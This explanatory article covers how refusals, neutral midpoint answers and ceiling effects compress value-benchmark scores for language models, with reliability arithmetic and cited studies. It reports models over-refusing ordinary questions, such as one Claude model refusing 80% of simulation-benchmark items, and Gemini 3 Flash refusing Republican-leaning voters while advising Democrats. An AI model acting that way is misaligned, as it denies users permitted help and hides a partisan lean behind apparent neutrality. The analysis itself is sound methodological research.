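# Score compression in value benchmarks for language models: refusals, neutral midpoints and ceiling effects

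## What value benchmarks measure and what it means for scores to be compressed

A value benchmark is a set of questions, statements or scenarios, called items, that researchers use to measure which values a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) endorses or acts on. A scoring rule turns the model's answers into a score for each value, and these scores together make up the model's value profile. Researchers then compare the profiles of different models to see which values each one favours.

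Value benchmarks often produce nearly identical profiles for different models. The models may really favour the same things. But the similarity can also come from score compression, in which the questions, or the models' way of responding to them, push the scores so close together that nobody can tell a difference between two models from noise.

### From answers to a profile

Many value benchmarks take their framework from research on people. Several use the one Schwartz (2021) describes in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*. This framework arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while pursuing a value gets in the way of those on the opposite side.

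| Value | What someone who ranks it high cares about | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
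| Security | Safety and stability, one's own and society's | Conservation |
| Conformity | Keeping to rules, not upsetting people | Conservation |
| Tradition | The customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of everyone, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) stress in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that no value on this list is good or bad in itself. People rank the values differently, and a questionnaire is a way to find out each person's ranking.

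Each item is a short portrait of a person. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) gives the newest wording for the European Social Survey, with statements such as "It is important to this person to be wealthy" (for power). Respondents rate how much the portrait resembles them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". A statement rated on an ordered scale like this is called a Likert item. Five-point and seven-point scales are also common and, unlike the six-point scale, have a midpoint.

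Scoring is mostly averaging. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the rule for the survey's older 21-item version. Scorers reverse the ratings so that a high number means strong endorsement, then average the items for each value. Universalism has three items and every other value has two. A respondent whose reversed ratings on the two conformity items are 5 and 4 therefore scores 4.5 on conformity.

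Researchers usually also subtract each respondent's average from that respondent's scores, because some respondents rate everything high. If one model rates benevolence 6, security 5 and power 4, and another rates them 5, 4 and 3, both end up with the profile +1, 0, −1. The subtraction removes the difference in their overall ratings. This is fine if the difference only reflects how each model uses the scale, but it loses information if the difference has another cause.

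*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a language model reads replies to real requests for help or advice and rates, on a six-point scale, how similar each reply is to its own thoughts. To decide which value each reply measures, the researchers first had people rate the same replies and fill in a Schwartz values questionnaire. A reply counts towards benevolence, for example, if people's ratings of it have a correlation of at least 0.3 with their benevolence scores. Each model rates the replies under six versions of the prompt, three of which reverse the order of the options. The researchers then average the ratings for each value and subtract the model's overall mean.

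Benchmarks can also score choices instead of ratings. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives models short scenarios with two defensible courses of action, one for each pole of a cultural dimension such as obedient versus emancipative. The score is the share of answers that fall on one pole, from 0 to 1.

### Accuracy and priorities

Some benchmarks about values have right answers. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) is a clear example because it uses the same ten Schwartz values. A model reads a short Russian text about a situation and names the value the text mainly expresses, plus two alternatives. The researchers then compare the answer with a reference label to get an accuracy score. This score doesn't measure how much weight the model gives each value, since a model could recognise power every time and still ignore it in its own advice.

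*Value Portrait* and *GYROval* describe priorities and have no answer key. Didenko and colleagues treat the presence or absence of a key as a basic distinction in the design of their own test, and they cite MoralChoice as a benchmark with both kinds of question. Human annotators mostly agree about the better action in 687 of its scenarios, so one can mark a model's answers to those right or wrong. They have no consensus on another 680, for which one can only record what the model chose.

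The distinction matters because identical scores mean different things on a recognition test and in a value profile. If twenty models all get 98 per cent on a recognition test, they have all learned to do the task. A value profile has no perfect score for models to converge on, so twenty matching profiles need an explanation. *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that existing questionnaires give quite different models near-identical profiles, and argues that a good value test should yield distinguishable results for distinct respondents. That is slightly too strong, because two models with the same priorities ought to get the same score. A good test needs scores that would have differed if the models' priorities had differed.

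### When differences are smaller than the error

Put a different set of benevolence items to the same model, or reword the prompt, and its benevolence score will move a little. So a set of scores varies for two reasons: the models differ, and each measurement is off by some amount. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, lays out the standard arithmetic, there for brain imaging, but it holds for any measurement. The variance one observes is the sum of the true variance and the error variance. An analyst can estimate the error from the standard errors of the scores, and what remains is the part that reflects differences between models:

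true share = (observed variance − error variance) / observed variance

Psychologists use the term reliability for the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences, in this case between models. Scores are compressed when the benchmark or the way models respond has narrowed the gaps between models so far that this share is close to zero.

Suppose four models score 6.1, 6.2, 6.2 and 6.3 for benevolence on a 7-point scale. Their mean is 6.2, and the observed variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.007. Suppose also that each score has a standard error of 0.15. (This would be the standard error with twenty items whose ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.67; with only two items per value, it would be about 0.47.) The error variance is then 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, more than three times the observed variance. Subtracting it from the observed variance gives a negative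 number, which by convention counts as zero, so the data show no difference between the four models. Under ordinary assumptions about the errors, four copies of the same model would score this close together only about one time in six.

Matheson calculates the smallest difference between two measurements that chance is unlikely to produce as √2 × 1.96 × the standard error, which is 0.42 here. The widest gap among the four models is 0.2, so chance could explain the difference between any two of them.

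Now suppose the scores had been 4.2, 5.1, 5.8 and 6.5, with the same standard error. The observed variance would be 0.97, and 98 per cent of it would reflect true differences between the models. The measurement would be no more precise than before, but reliability would be higher because the models are further apart. Reliability therefore depends on what is being tested as well as on the test. Matheson gives the example of a bathroom scale, which can tell a brick from a feather but not one brick from another. Similarly, evidence that a questionnaire distinguishes well between people, who differ a great deal in their priorities, does not show that it can distinguish between language models, which may differ much less.

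Fisher (1992), in *Reliability, Separation, Strata Statistics*, notes that when the share is below 0.5, the differences between scores are mainly error. At 0.8, about three levels can be distinguished. If the spread of the four models at 6.1 to 6.3 stayed the same, the standard error would have to fall from 0.15 to under 0.06 for their share to reach 0.5, which would take nearly seven times as many items.

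The error term in the formula is easy to get wrong. One mistake is to count repeated answers as new evidence. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models each of 225 items 30 times, with output randomness set to zero, and the models nearly always repeated their answers. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. For the four models above, the same mistake would reduce the standard error from 0.15 to 0.027 and raise the calculated true share from zero to 89 per cent, making an uninformative comparison look reliable. The opposite mistake is to include error that the models share. When all the models answer the same items, an unlucky draw of items shifts their scores together. That part of the error cancels when one compares the models, so the standard error in the formula should exclude it.

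In classical test theory, a true score is the average a respondent would get over endless independent repetitions, as *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* explains. It therefore includes any stable bias as well as the value being measured. In *GYROval*, the pole that counts towards the score is the second option in about nine out of ten of the items where Didenko and colleagues could identify it, and the main run kept the order of the options fixed. A model that consistently prefers second options (a position bias) would get a higher score every time, and the formula would count the excess as a true difference.

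Real data can be as uninformative as the invented example. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five prompt formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to a model's welfare, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. Five of the models gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. For four of the 15 outcomes, the estimated variance between models was negative, so Hung set it to zero. Hung warned that this means the design could not separate the models from noise, not that the models are the same. Only one outcome, whether to keep human oversight, reached a reliability of 0.8.

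These four outcomes are not straightforward cases of compression, though. On the deletion of a model's weights, the models differed a good deal within a given prompt format, but the differences changed from one format to the next. A true share can fall to zero because the scores are close together or because the error is large, and only the first is compression. Looking at the two variances separately before dividing one by the other helps distinguish these causes.

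The estimate is imprecise when it is based on only a few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.25 for five models across several safety benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.88. Even a well-estimated share near zero may mean that the models agree. This is plausible, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models Schwartz-based questions and found that the advanced ones clustered in a narrow region.

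### Models that look alike and profiles that look flat

People often run together two patterns that both look like "no differences". Here are three invented models on a 7-point scale.

| | Benevolence | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Model B | 6.1 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Model C | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In a table with a row for each model and a column for each value, scores are compressed when different models score close together within a column, and a model's profile is flat when its own scores are close together across its row. The two can occur together, as when every model rates everything 4, but neither implies the other. For example, models A and B may have similar scores even though each has strong priorities, while model C is easy to tell from both because it rates no value much above another.

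Han and colleagues found both kinds of compression in one set of results. Most of their 44 models scored benevolence, security and self-direction high and power, achievement and tradition low, so scores differed clearly between values but little between models. Within a model family, however, the smaller models gave similar scores to all ten values, while the larger ones showed distinct preferences. Reporting only that "the models hardly differ" would confuse the similarity between models with the smaller models' flat scores across values.

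The method of questioning can also compress scores. *STONIC* (2026) profiles open-weight models through several interfaces. Under one, the group profile has self-direction at +0.84 and conformity, ninth of the ten values, at −0.64. Under another, conformity ranks first, but the listed scores all lie between −0.02 and +0.03. The sizes are hard to compare because the two sets of scores may use different units, and they come from different numbers of models. Still, the second ranking rests on gaps of a few thousandths, which give little basis for ordering the values.

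The spread between models also depends on the items. Didenko and colleagues publish scores for twenty models, split here by the role the model plays. When the models act as agents on a user's behalf, their shares of second-option answers (mostly the emancipative or secular choice) range from 0.35 to 0.79. When the same twenty models judge someone else's behaviour, the shares range from 0.65 to 0.89, and the variance between models is less than a third as large.

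### Who needs the differences

A company choosing between models for hiring or customer service wants to know whether one gives more weight to rules and another to individual choice. If the benchmark gives both the same score, the company will choose on price, which is reasonable only if the benchmark would have detected a difference that mattered.

Compressed scores are also a problem for auditors. Didenko and colleagues describe governments that worry foreign-trained models will carry foreign norms into local decisions and that increasingly require audits of them. An auditor may have only one model to examine and a standard to compare it with, but still needs to know how other models score. If every model gets about 6.2 whatever its training, a 6.2 is no evidence that this one meets the standard.

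Tracking changes between versions of a model is probably the most demanding use, since a developer's update may shift the model's priorities only slightly. If each score has a standard error of 0.15, a difference between two scores must be about 0.42 to stand out from chance. A rise in conformity from 5.9 to 6.2 is smaller than that, so it doesn't show whether the update changed the model.

### What presses the scores together

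Three patterns of response can compress scores. A model may refuse to take a position, either in free text or through an opt-out the benchmark offers. When several models refuse the same contentious items, the benchmark loses the answers most likely to distinguish them. A model may also give a midpoint response, choosing the neutral middle of the scale or an equivalent such as "depends", which puts its score near the centre whatever it would favour if it had to pick. Finally, a moral question may be so easy that nearly every model answers at or close to the maximum. This is called a ceiling effect, and it leaves no room higher on the scale to show differences between models.

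## Refusals: when a model declines to state a view

Models often decline to answer questions about values. When asked how strongly it agrees that the government should prioritize economic growth over economic equality, a model may say that it has no political opinions, or describe both sides without taking one. Researchers then have to decide how to score these responses, and their choice can hide real differences between models or make models with similar views appear different.

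### Four kinds of non-answer

Some models decline by saying they have no views. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Google's Gemini kept refusing, saying that an AI has no political beliefs or personal preferences. Such a reply doesn't show which way the model leans when a user asks it for advice.

A safety refusal, by contrast, occurs when the model's training or a separate filter blocks a request because of its subject or wording. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a test of how models choose between risky options, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused every call in some conditions where the decision concerned the model itself. When a human stood to benefit, the refusal rate was 69 per cent. The size of the gamble didn't explain the pattern, and the filter returned a refusal code without a reason. Two related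 models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, did not refuse any calls. These refusals should not be interpreted as an attitude to risk.

Some benchmarks offer an opt-out, such as "prefer not to answer". A model that chooses it is following the instructions, so how often models opt out depends partly on how the benchmark words the offer.

Finally, a reply may be unreadable because it is blank, cut off or in the wrong format. In *GYROval*, the benchmark of two-option scenarios, 2,658 of 148,500 English replies contained no usable choice, but Didenko and colleagues found only 51 explicit refusals among them. Hung also counted refusals separately from unreadable replies in the model-welfare study. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of the calls, and another 14.7 per cent of its replies were malformed. Counting every unusable reply as a refusal would have doubled its apparent refusal rate to 36.7 per cent.

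Replies are hard to sort into these kinds. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a typical rule, which flags a free-text response as a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it is shorter than 50 characters. The original search missed several refusals because they used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. A length limit can also flag real answers as refusals, since "I strongly agree" has only 16 characters.

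A refusal can contain a number that looks like an answer. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) describes replies in which GPT-5 declined to rate a norm for a particular society and gave a general estimate instead. Software that extracts the first number would record that estimate as the rating for that society. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a more cautious method, in which two language models label every reply and the analysis excludes those on which they disagree.

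### What goes into the score instead

The simplest way to score refusals is to leave them out and average the remaining answers. A scorer who wants a number for every item can enter the midpoint instead, but this makes the doubtful assumption that declining to state a view is the same as being neutral. A refusal can also count as a "no". This happens almost by accident in benchmarks that give 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else, because a refusal never matches.

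The table applies these rules to two invented pairs of models on a 7-point agreement scale. It assumes that each model's average score on the items it refused would have been the same as its average on the items it answered.

| Rule | Answers at 6 and 2, both refuse 80% | Both answer at 6, refuse 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the answer out | 6.0 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 6.0 |
| Enter the midpoint (4) | 4.4 and 3.6 | 5.8 and 4.2 |
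| Enter a "no" (1) | 2.0 and 1.2 | 5.5 and 1.5 |

In the first pair, entering any fixed number shrinks a gap of 4 to 0.8. The reason is visible in the formula for the score:

score = (1 − refusal rate) × average answer + refusal rate × number entered

If both models refuse equally often, the last term is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The remaining difference is the original gap multiplied by one minus the refusal rate, here 0.2.

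Both models in the second pair answer at 6, so there is no real gap between them. Midpoint coding still puts them 1.6 points apart, and coding refusals as "no" puts them 4 points apart, as much as the real difference in the first pair. This false gap equals the difference in refusal rates multiplied by the distance between the models' answers and the number entered for a refusal. Midpoint coding can therefore shrink the difference between one pair of models and exaggerate the difference between another in the same table of results.

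The shrinkage can make a real difference too small to distinguish from noise. Suppose two models average 4.5 and 3.5 on twenty items, with ratings that have a standard deviation of 0.67. Without refusals, the gap of 1 is well above 0.42, the smallest difference that chance is unlikely to produce. If both models refuse 80 per cent of the items at random and each refusal is scored as 4, the gap falls to 0.2. The noise also falls because many of the scores are now identical, but the smallest detectable difference is still about 0.22.

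*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments in text, not their values, but it shows how counting refusals as failures can distort a comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 41 per cent of the items and Claude Fable 5 refused 80 per cent, nearly always because the request triggered a restriction on cybersecurity content. On the items they answered, the two models scored 36.62 and 36.84 per cent. Counting refusals as failures lowers the scores to about 22 and 7 per cent, which makes Claude Fable 5.1 look about three times as good as Claude Fable 5.

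Leaving refusals out looks like the best rule in the invented table only because the refused items are assumed to resemble the others. Suppose a benchmark has ten bland items, which models A and B both rate 6, and ten contentious ones, which A would rate 6 and B would rate 2. If both models answered every item, A would average 6 and B would average 4. If both refuse the contentious items, both average 6, and the difference disappears even though no refusal was scored as a midpoint. *GlobeBench* similarly warns that its scores without refusals depend on which items each model answered, so they cannot be compared across models.

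Dropping a question for every model if any model doesn't answer it restores a common set of questions. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) did this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, after putting questions on values and opinions from the European Social Survey to ten models, twenty times each. They kept only the questions that every model answered, which removed 8 of 53. Most of those 8 were on controversial topics or specific institutions, so the rule makes the comparison fair but removes some of the questions most likely to show a difference.

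The loss of items did not compress Wightman and colleagues' results, though. They scored how closely each model's answers matched those of survey respondents, from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.607 to 0.746 on all the questions each model had answered and from 0.581 to 0.745 on the common set. These scores measure closeness to people rather than provide a value profile, and the first range compares models on slightly different questions. Still, dropping contentious items evidently need not make models' scores more similar if the models differ on the remaining items.

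Another approach is to ask again. Brookings responded to each refusal with an instruction to choose one of the options, up to five times. Nearly all the chatbots chose an option after one or two of these instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept refusing far more often than its predecessor, and sometimes when it did choose, it described the choice as arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted. Repeated asking fills the gaps in the data, but it doesn't establish whether the answers reflect the model's priorities, a problem shared by every forced-choice format.

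Some studies drop the model instead, so the spread of scores they report covers only the models that answered. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* leaves Claude Opus 5.5 out of its analysis. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, excluded a model from an analysis if more than 10 per cent of its answers were missing in any one condition. Claude 4.5 Haiku exceeded that limit in all four of their experiments, so it was left out of the main comparisons.

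### Does avoidance mean less bias?

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, tried to measure refusal separately from ideological leaning. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues, including taxation, gun rights and immigration, and had eight experts and peers review them. They tested six models: ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3.2 1B (a small model from Meta), and a liberal and a conservative version of each, which they made by further training.

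Every model responded to every statement 105 times in free text, for a total of 11,025 replies per model. Another language model, Mistral Small, then sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or into "prefer not to answer".

Wachter and colleagues analysed the results with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's hidden trait and each item's properties together. In the first stage, the trait is the tendency to avoid answering. The usual form of the equation they chose is:

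probability of refusing = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to avoid answering, and β is the value of θ at which a model would refuse the item half the time. α sets how sharply the item separates avoidant models from willing ones. When α is 2, a model refuses 88 per cent of the time if its θ is one unit above β, and 12 per cent of the time if it is one unit below. The statement on growth and equality mentioned at the start of this section had the largest α of all 105, so whether a model refused it was an especially good guide to whether it would refuse the others.

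The second stage uses only the replies that expressed agreement or disagreement. It estimates a new θ, which here represents the model's position from left to right, based on how strongly each one agreed or disagreed. The equation allows the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" to be larger on one statement than on another, whereas a plain average would treat all steps as equal.

The refusal rates differed enormously:

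| Family | Ordinary version | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

In the second stage, the ordinary versions fell between their liberal and conservative counterparts. Wachter and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf models are far less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested, because they mostly avoid taking a stance.

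A user who asked ChatGPT 3.5 for its opinion on these statements would rarely have received a partisan one, and earlier tests that did not allow refusals would have missed that. If bias means giving partisan statements to users who ask such questions, then avoidance reduces it.

A refusal rate doesn't show which way a model leans, so the analysis needed a second stage. ChatGPT 3.5 refused 92.55 per cent of the time, which left that stage with only about eight answers from each run through the 105 statements, and those eight may not be representative. Falling between two deliberately partisan models is also a weak test of balance, since a moderately left-leaning model would fall there too.

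The refusal rates are also hard to compare because the liberal and conservative versions were told to reflect liberal or conservative values, while the ordinary versions were told only that they were conversational assistants. The drop in refusals could come from those instructions as much as from the training. The sorting scheme also had no category for balanced replies, so an answer that weighed both sides would probably have been counted as "prefer not to answer". Wachter and colleagues call their work a pilot study and warn that the choice of partisan models strongly affects the results.

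Refusals are more revealing when the expected result is known. In the AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users*, Jan Zilinsky of the Technical University of Munich had simulated voters describe their politics and ask twelve models whether to vote Democrat or Republican. The instructions explicitly allowed the reply "I cannot assist you". The descriptions came in matched pairs, such as "I am socially and economically liberal" and its conservative counterpart, so an even-handed model should have refused both sides equally often.

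Gemini 3 Flash refused 91.7 per cent of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT 3.5 did on the ideological statements. All ten of its recommendations were for the Democrats. It refused every Republican-leaning voter, including those who called themselves conservative without reservation. Mistral Large 3 also recommended Democrats more often than Republicans (30.8 against 16.7 per cent of replies), while Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite (33.3 against 41.7 per cent). Ten answers from one model are a small sample, and advising a voter is different from stating an opinion, but they are enough to show that a model can refuse nearly every question and still favour one side in the few it answers.

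The same experiment shows how dropping refusals compresses scores. All 700 recommendations matched the voter's stated leaning, so all twelve models score 100 per cent when only replies containing a recommendation are counted. Their refusal rates ranged from 6.7 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, but the scores don't reflect that difference.

### How often current models refuse

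ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B are now outdated, and their high refusal rates don't show how newer models respond to an ordinary values questionnaire. Replies to the survey questions that Wightman and colleagues used are better evidence. The percentage of replies that gave no answer is listed below for eight of their ten models.

| Model | All 53 questions | The 45 questions every model answered |
|---|---|---|
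| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Refusal rates show no common trend across versions. OpenAI's rate fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A benchmark that scores refusals as midpoints would record both changes as shifts in values.

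Refusal rates also vary widely between tests. GPT-5.2 refused 12.2 per cent of the time on the survey and 66.7 per cent when Zilinsky's voters asked for advice and the instructions allowed it to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 19.5 and 65.0 per cent of the time on the same two tests, but gave usable answers to all the *GYROval* scenarios. In the study of everyday norms, GPT-5 refused 195 of 82,935 calls, or 0.24 per cent.

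Hung found a similar pattern within a single study. A prompt that asked models to value one outcome in terms of another got 71.9 per cent valid answers and 8.6 per cent refusals. A prompt that used a graded verbal scale got 92.3 per cent valid answers. Hung concluded that refusal depends on the combination of model and instrument, which means a refusal rate from one benchmark is a poor basis for correcting scores on another.

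Giving the model a character to play can nearly eliminate refusals. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Gemini and GPT-5-mini answered survey questions as simulated respondents, 14,000 times per question. On responsibility for climate change, the software read all of GPT-5-mini's answers and all but one of Gemini's. Among the survey's human respondents, 332 said they didn't know, refused or gave no answer. But the models' answers describe the character, so they are little use for finding out what the model favours.

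### Why refusals are not a random loss

The refusals in these studies are far from random, so excluding them can bias the scores as well as make them less precise. Excluding them would only reduce precision if models refused items at random, a pattern statisticians call "missing completely at random".

Refusals cluster on certain questions. The rates in the table above imply that GPT-5.5 refused about 28 per cent of the time on the eight questions that Wightman and colleagues dropped, against 0.4 per cent on the others. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures are about 71 and 12 per cent. Mistral Medium 3.5 is an exception, since its rate hardly changed without those questions. Four of the eight questions are also the ones that survey respondents most often left unanswered.

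Refusals also depend on the information given with the question. Pate and colleagues repeated four experiments from political psychology with ten models. In one, the model read about fracking or carbon nanotubes and then rated its support for the technology. Some versions added politicised information or a warning against it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the number of missing answers varied with the information supplied, so an average over the remaining answers would give too little weight to the conditions in which these models answered least often. Across the four experiments, models built to reason before answering fell below the required number of answers 11 times, compared with 7 times for the other models.

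Refusal rates can also depend on the identity in the prompt. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, now an old model, answer a survey on abortion as 627 different women. It refused for 8 to 10 per cent of them in each run, but the rate was 8.1 per cent for White personas and 75.0 per cent for those whose race was given as "Other". Deleting the refusals would therefore have removed most of the "Other" group. The reasons given for refusing included the topic itself, answer options that might stigmatise women who had had abortions, and the involvement of a minor.

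Refusals damage a value score most when they depend on the answer the model would otherwise have given. Refusals that cluster by topic or persona don't prove this dependence, because the withheld answers are unknown. The voting test comes closest to showing it, because the voter's description determines which recommendation to expect. Gemini 3 Flash withheld all of its Republican recommendations but only some of its Democratic ones, and averaging the recommendations it did make can't correct for that bias.

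In *GYROval*, the handling of missing replies had little effect on how well the models' rankings agreed across roles, topics and other conditions. Didenko and colleagues either left missing replies out or filled them in with the most common answer to the item. They combined this choice with others, such as whether to keep a duplicated item and whether to exclude items with fewer than five valid runs, to produce 48 versions of the analysis. They measured agreement with a coefficient that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Filling in the missing replies changed the coefficient by at most 0.0051.

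The check covers only a mild version of the problem, since fewer than 2 per cent of the English replies were missing and most of those were blank or unreadable. The procedure for filling gaps also seems to have skipped the hardest cases. It replaced 1,518 of the 2,658 missing replies. The remaining 1,140 are exactly 38 sets of 30 runs, and Didenko and colleagues report 38 cases in which a model gave no usable reply to an item in any run. So the procedure apparently filled a gap only where the same model had answered the same item in another run. This is a sensible way to repair formatting failures, but the check provides little evidence about a benchmark on which models consistently refuse a fifth of the questions.

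With refusal rates that high, a range is less misleading than a single score. The lower end assumes that every refused item would have received the lowest rating, and the upper end assumes the highest. The two models that answer at 6 and 2 each refuse 80 per cent of a 7-point questionnaire. The first could have a true average from 2.0 to 6.8 and the second from 1.2 to 6.0, so the data don't show which is higher. If each refused only 10 per cent, the ranges would narrow to 5.5–6.1 and 1.9–2.5, and the first would certainly be higher.

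## Neutral midpoints: what a middle answer can mean

If a researcher records every refusal as a 4, the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale, readers can see that choice and undo it. A 4 that the model picks itself looks like any other rating and is averaged with the rest. Both can make measured differences between models smaller than the real ones. But a 4 may also accurately reflect a model's position.

A respondent rating the statement "People should follow rules even when nobody is watching" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) could choose 4 for any of at least six reasons.

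| Meaning | The thought behind the 4 |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | My view is halfway between agreeing and disagreeing |
| Uncertainty | I haven't worked out what I think |
| Ambivalence | There are strong reasons on both sides |
| "It depends" | Yes for safety rules, no for petty ones |
| "Does not apply to me" | Nothing in my situation fits the statement |
| Polite refusal | I have a view and would rather not give it |

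A middle answer clearly represents a position in the middle of the scale only when it means neutrality. Someone who means "it depends" might answer 7 if the statement mentioned safety rules and 2 if it mentioned petty ones.

### Why people choose the middle

Survey researchers have long suspected that people use the midpoint to save effort. In 1991 Jon Krosnick used the term "satisficing" for respondents settling for an acceptable answer because finding the best one would take more thought. For example, someone who leans towards agreement might pick the midpoint to get the question over with.

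Kulas and Stachowski (2009), in *Middle category endorsement in odd-numbered Likert response scales*, found a pattern that doesn't fit this explanation well. People took relatively long to choose the middle option on personality items, often used it to mean "it depends", and chose it much more often when the item was unclear. They seem to have been struggling with the question rather than skipping it. Kulas, Stachowski and Haynes (2008), in *Middle response functioning in Likert-responses to personality items*, found that people also used the midpoint for statements that didn't apply to them, even when the instructions implied they could skip those statements. This misuse did not harm the questionnaires' reliability or validity.

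In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked survey respondents directly what they meant by a middle answer. In face-to-face interviews, 3,113 people in Britain each answered one of three questions, on the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology or the merits of genetically modified food. Interviewers then asked everyone who had chosen "neither/nor" whether they had an opinion right in the middle or no opinion. Most said they had no opinion. Only 16 per cent said their opinion was in the middle on the European Commission, 13 per cent on nanotechnology and 25 per cent on genetically modified food.

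People who chose the midpoint when they meant "don't know" claimed more interest in politics or science than people who said "don't know" openly, although for nanotechnology the difference just missed statistical significance. Sturgis and colleagues concluded that the midpoint lets people who feel they ought to have an opinion save face. Printing "don't know" on the answer card made no difference to how many chose the midpoint. The topics were deliberately obscure, so fewer people would probably use the midpoint to mean "don't know" on familiar issues. Training that discourages a language model from giving opinions could also lead it to choose the midpoint, even though it has no embarrassment to avoid.

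Some people choose the midpoint while they are still forming an opinion. Raaijmakers, van Hoof and colleagues (2000), in *Adolescents' Midpoint Responses on Likert-Type Scale Items*, put the same political statements to young people in the Netherlands twice, three years apart. Those who had first answered "don't know" moved to the midpoint more often than expected by chance, and to agreement or disagreement less often. Moves from the midpoint to "don't know" were rarer than expected by chance, so the two answers weren't interchangeable. The midpoint often meant "undecided", even though the questionnaire also offered "don't know".

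An ambivalent respondent has strong reasons on both sides of a question. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies of how removing the neutral option changes consumers' judgments. The change was larger for products with strong good and bad features than for products that were average in every respect. Removing the neutral option also led people to favour whichever alternative was better on the more important attribute, and made them more averse to risk. If models react similarly, removing the midpoint will change their answers most on items with strong considerations on both sides, which are often the items that matter most in a value benchmark.

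A middle answer can even indicate an extreme. Murray, Booth and Molenaar (2016), in *When Middle Really Means "Top" or "Bottom"*, analysed 158 items from the 16PF5, a personality questionnaire that offers a positive answer, a negative answer and "?". They had data from 10,261 people in the United States and 1,212 in the United Kingdom. Their nominal response model is a form of item response theory that doesn't assume the options come in any order. It is usually written as:

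probability of option x = e^(aₓθ + cₓ) / (the sum of e^(aθ + c) over all the options)

Here θ is the person's level of the trait, c reflects how popular an option is in general, and a sets how the option's appeal changes as the trait increases. Scoring the answers 0, 1 and 2 makes sense only if the a for "?" lies between the other two. In many cases it lay above both, so choosing "?" indicated more of the trait than choosing the positive answer, and in some others it lay below both. Murray and colleagues give the example of highly neurotic people, who may be less certain of their answers and so choose "?" more often. Scoring "?" as 1 would make them look less neurotic than they are.

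### The same average from different answers

Suppose three models each rate the same four statements about tradition many times on a 7-point scale.

| Model | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation of all answers | Standard deviation within each statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Always 1 on two statements, always 7 on the other two | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 half the time and 7 half the time on every statement | 4 | 3 | 3 |

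A benchmark that publishes only averages would give all three the same score. The overall spread distinguishes A from the others, but to tell B from C one has to look at each statement separately:

total variance = variance between the statements' means + average variance within statements

This is 9 + 0 for B and 0 + 9 for C. B's answers are firm but cancel out in the average, while C's answers to the same question contradict each other.

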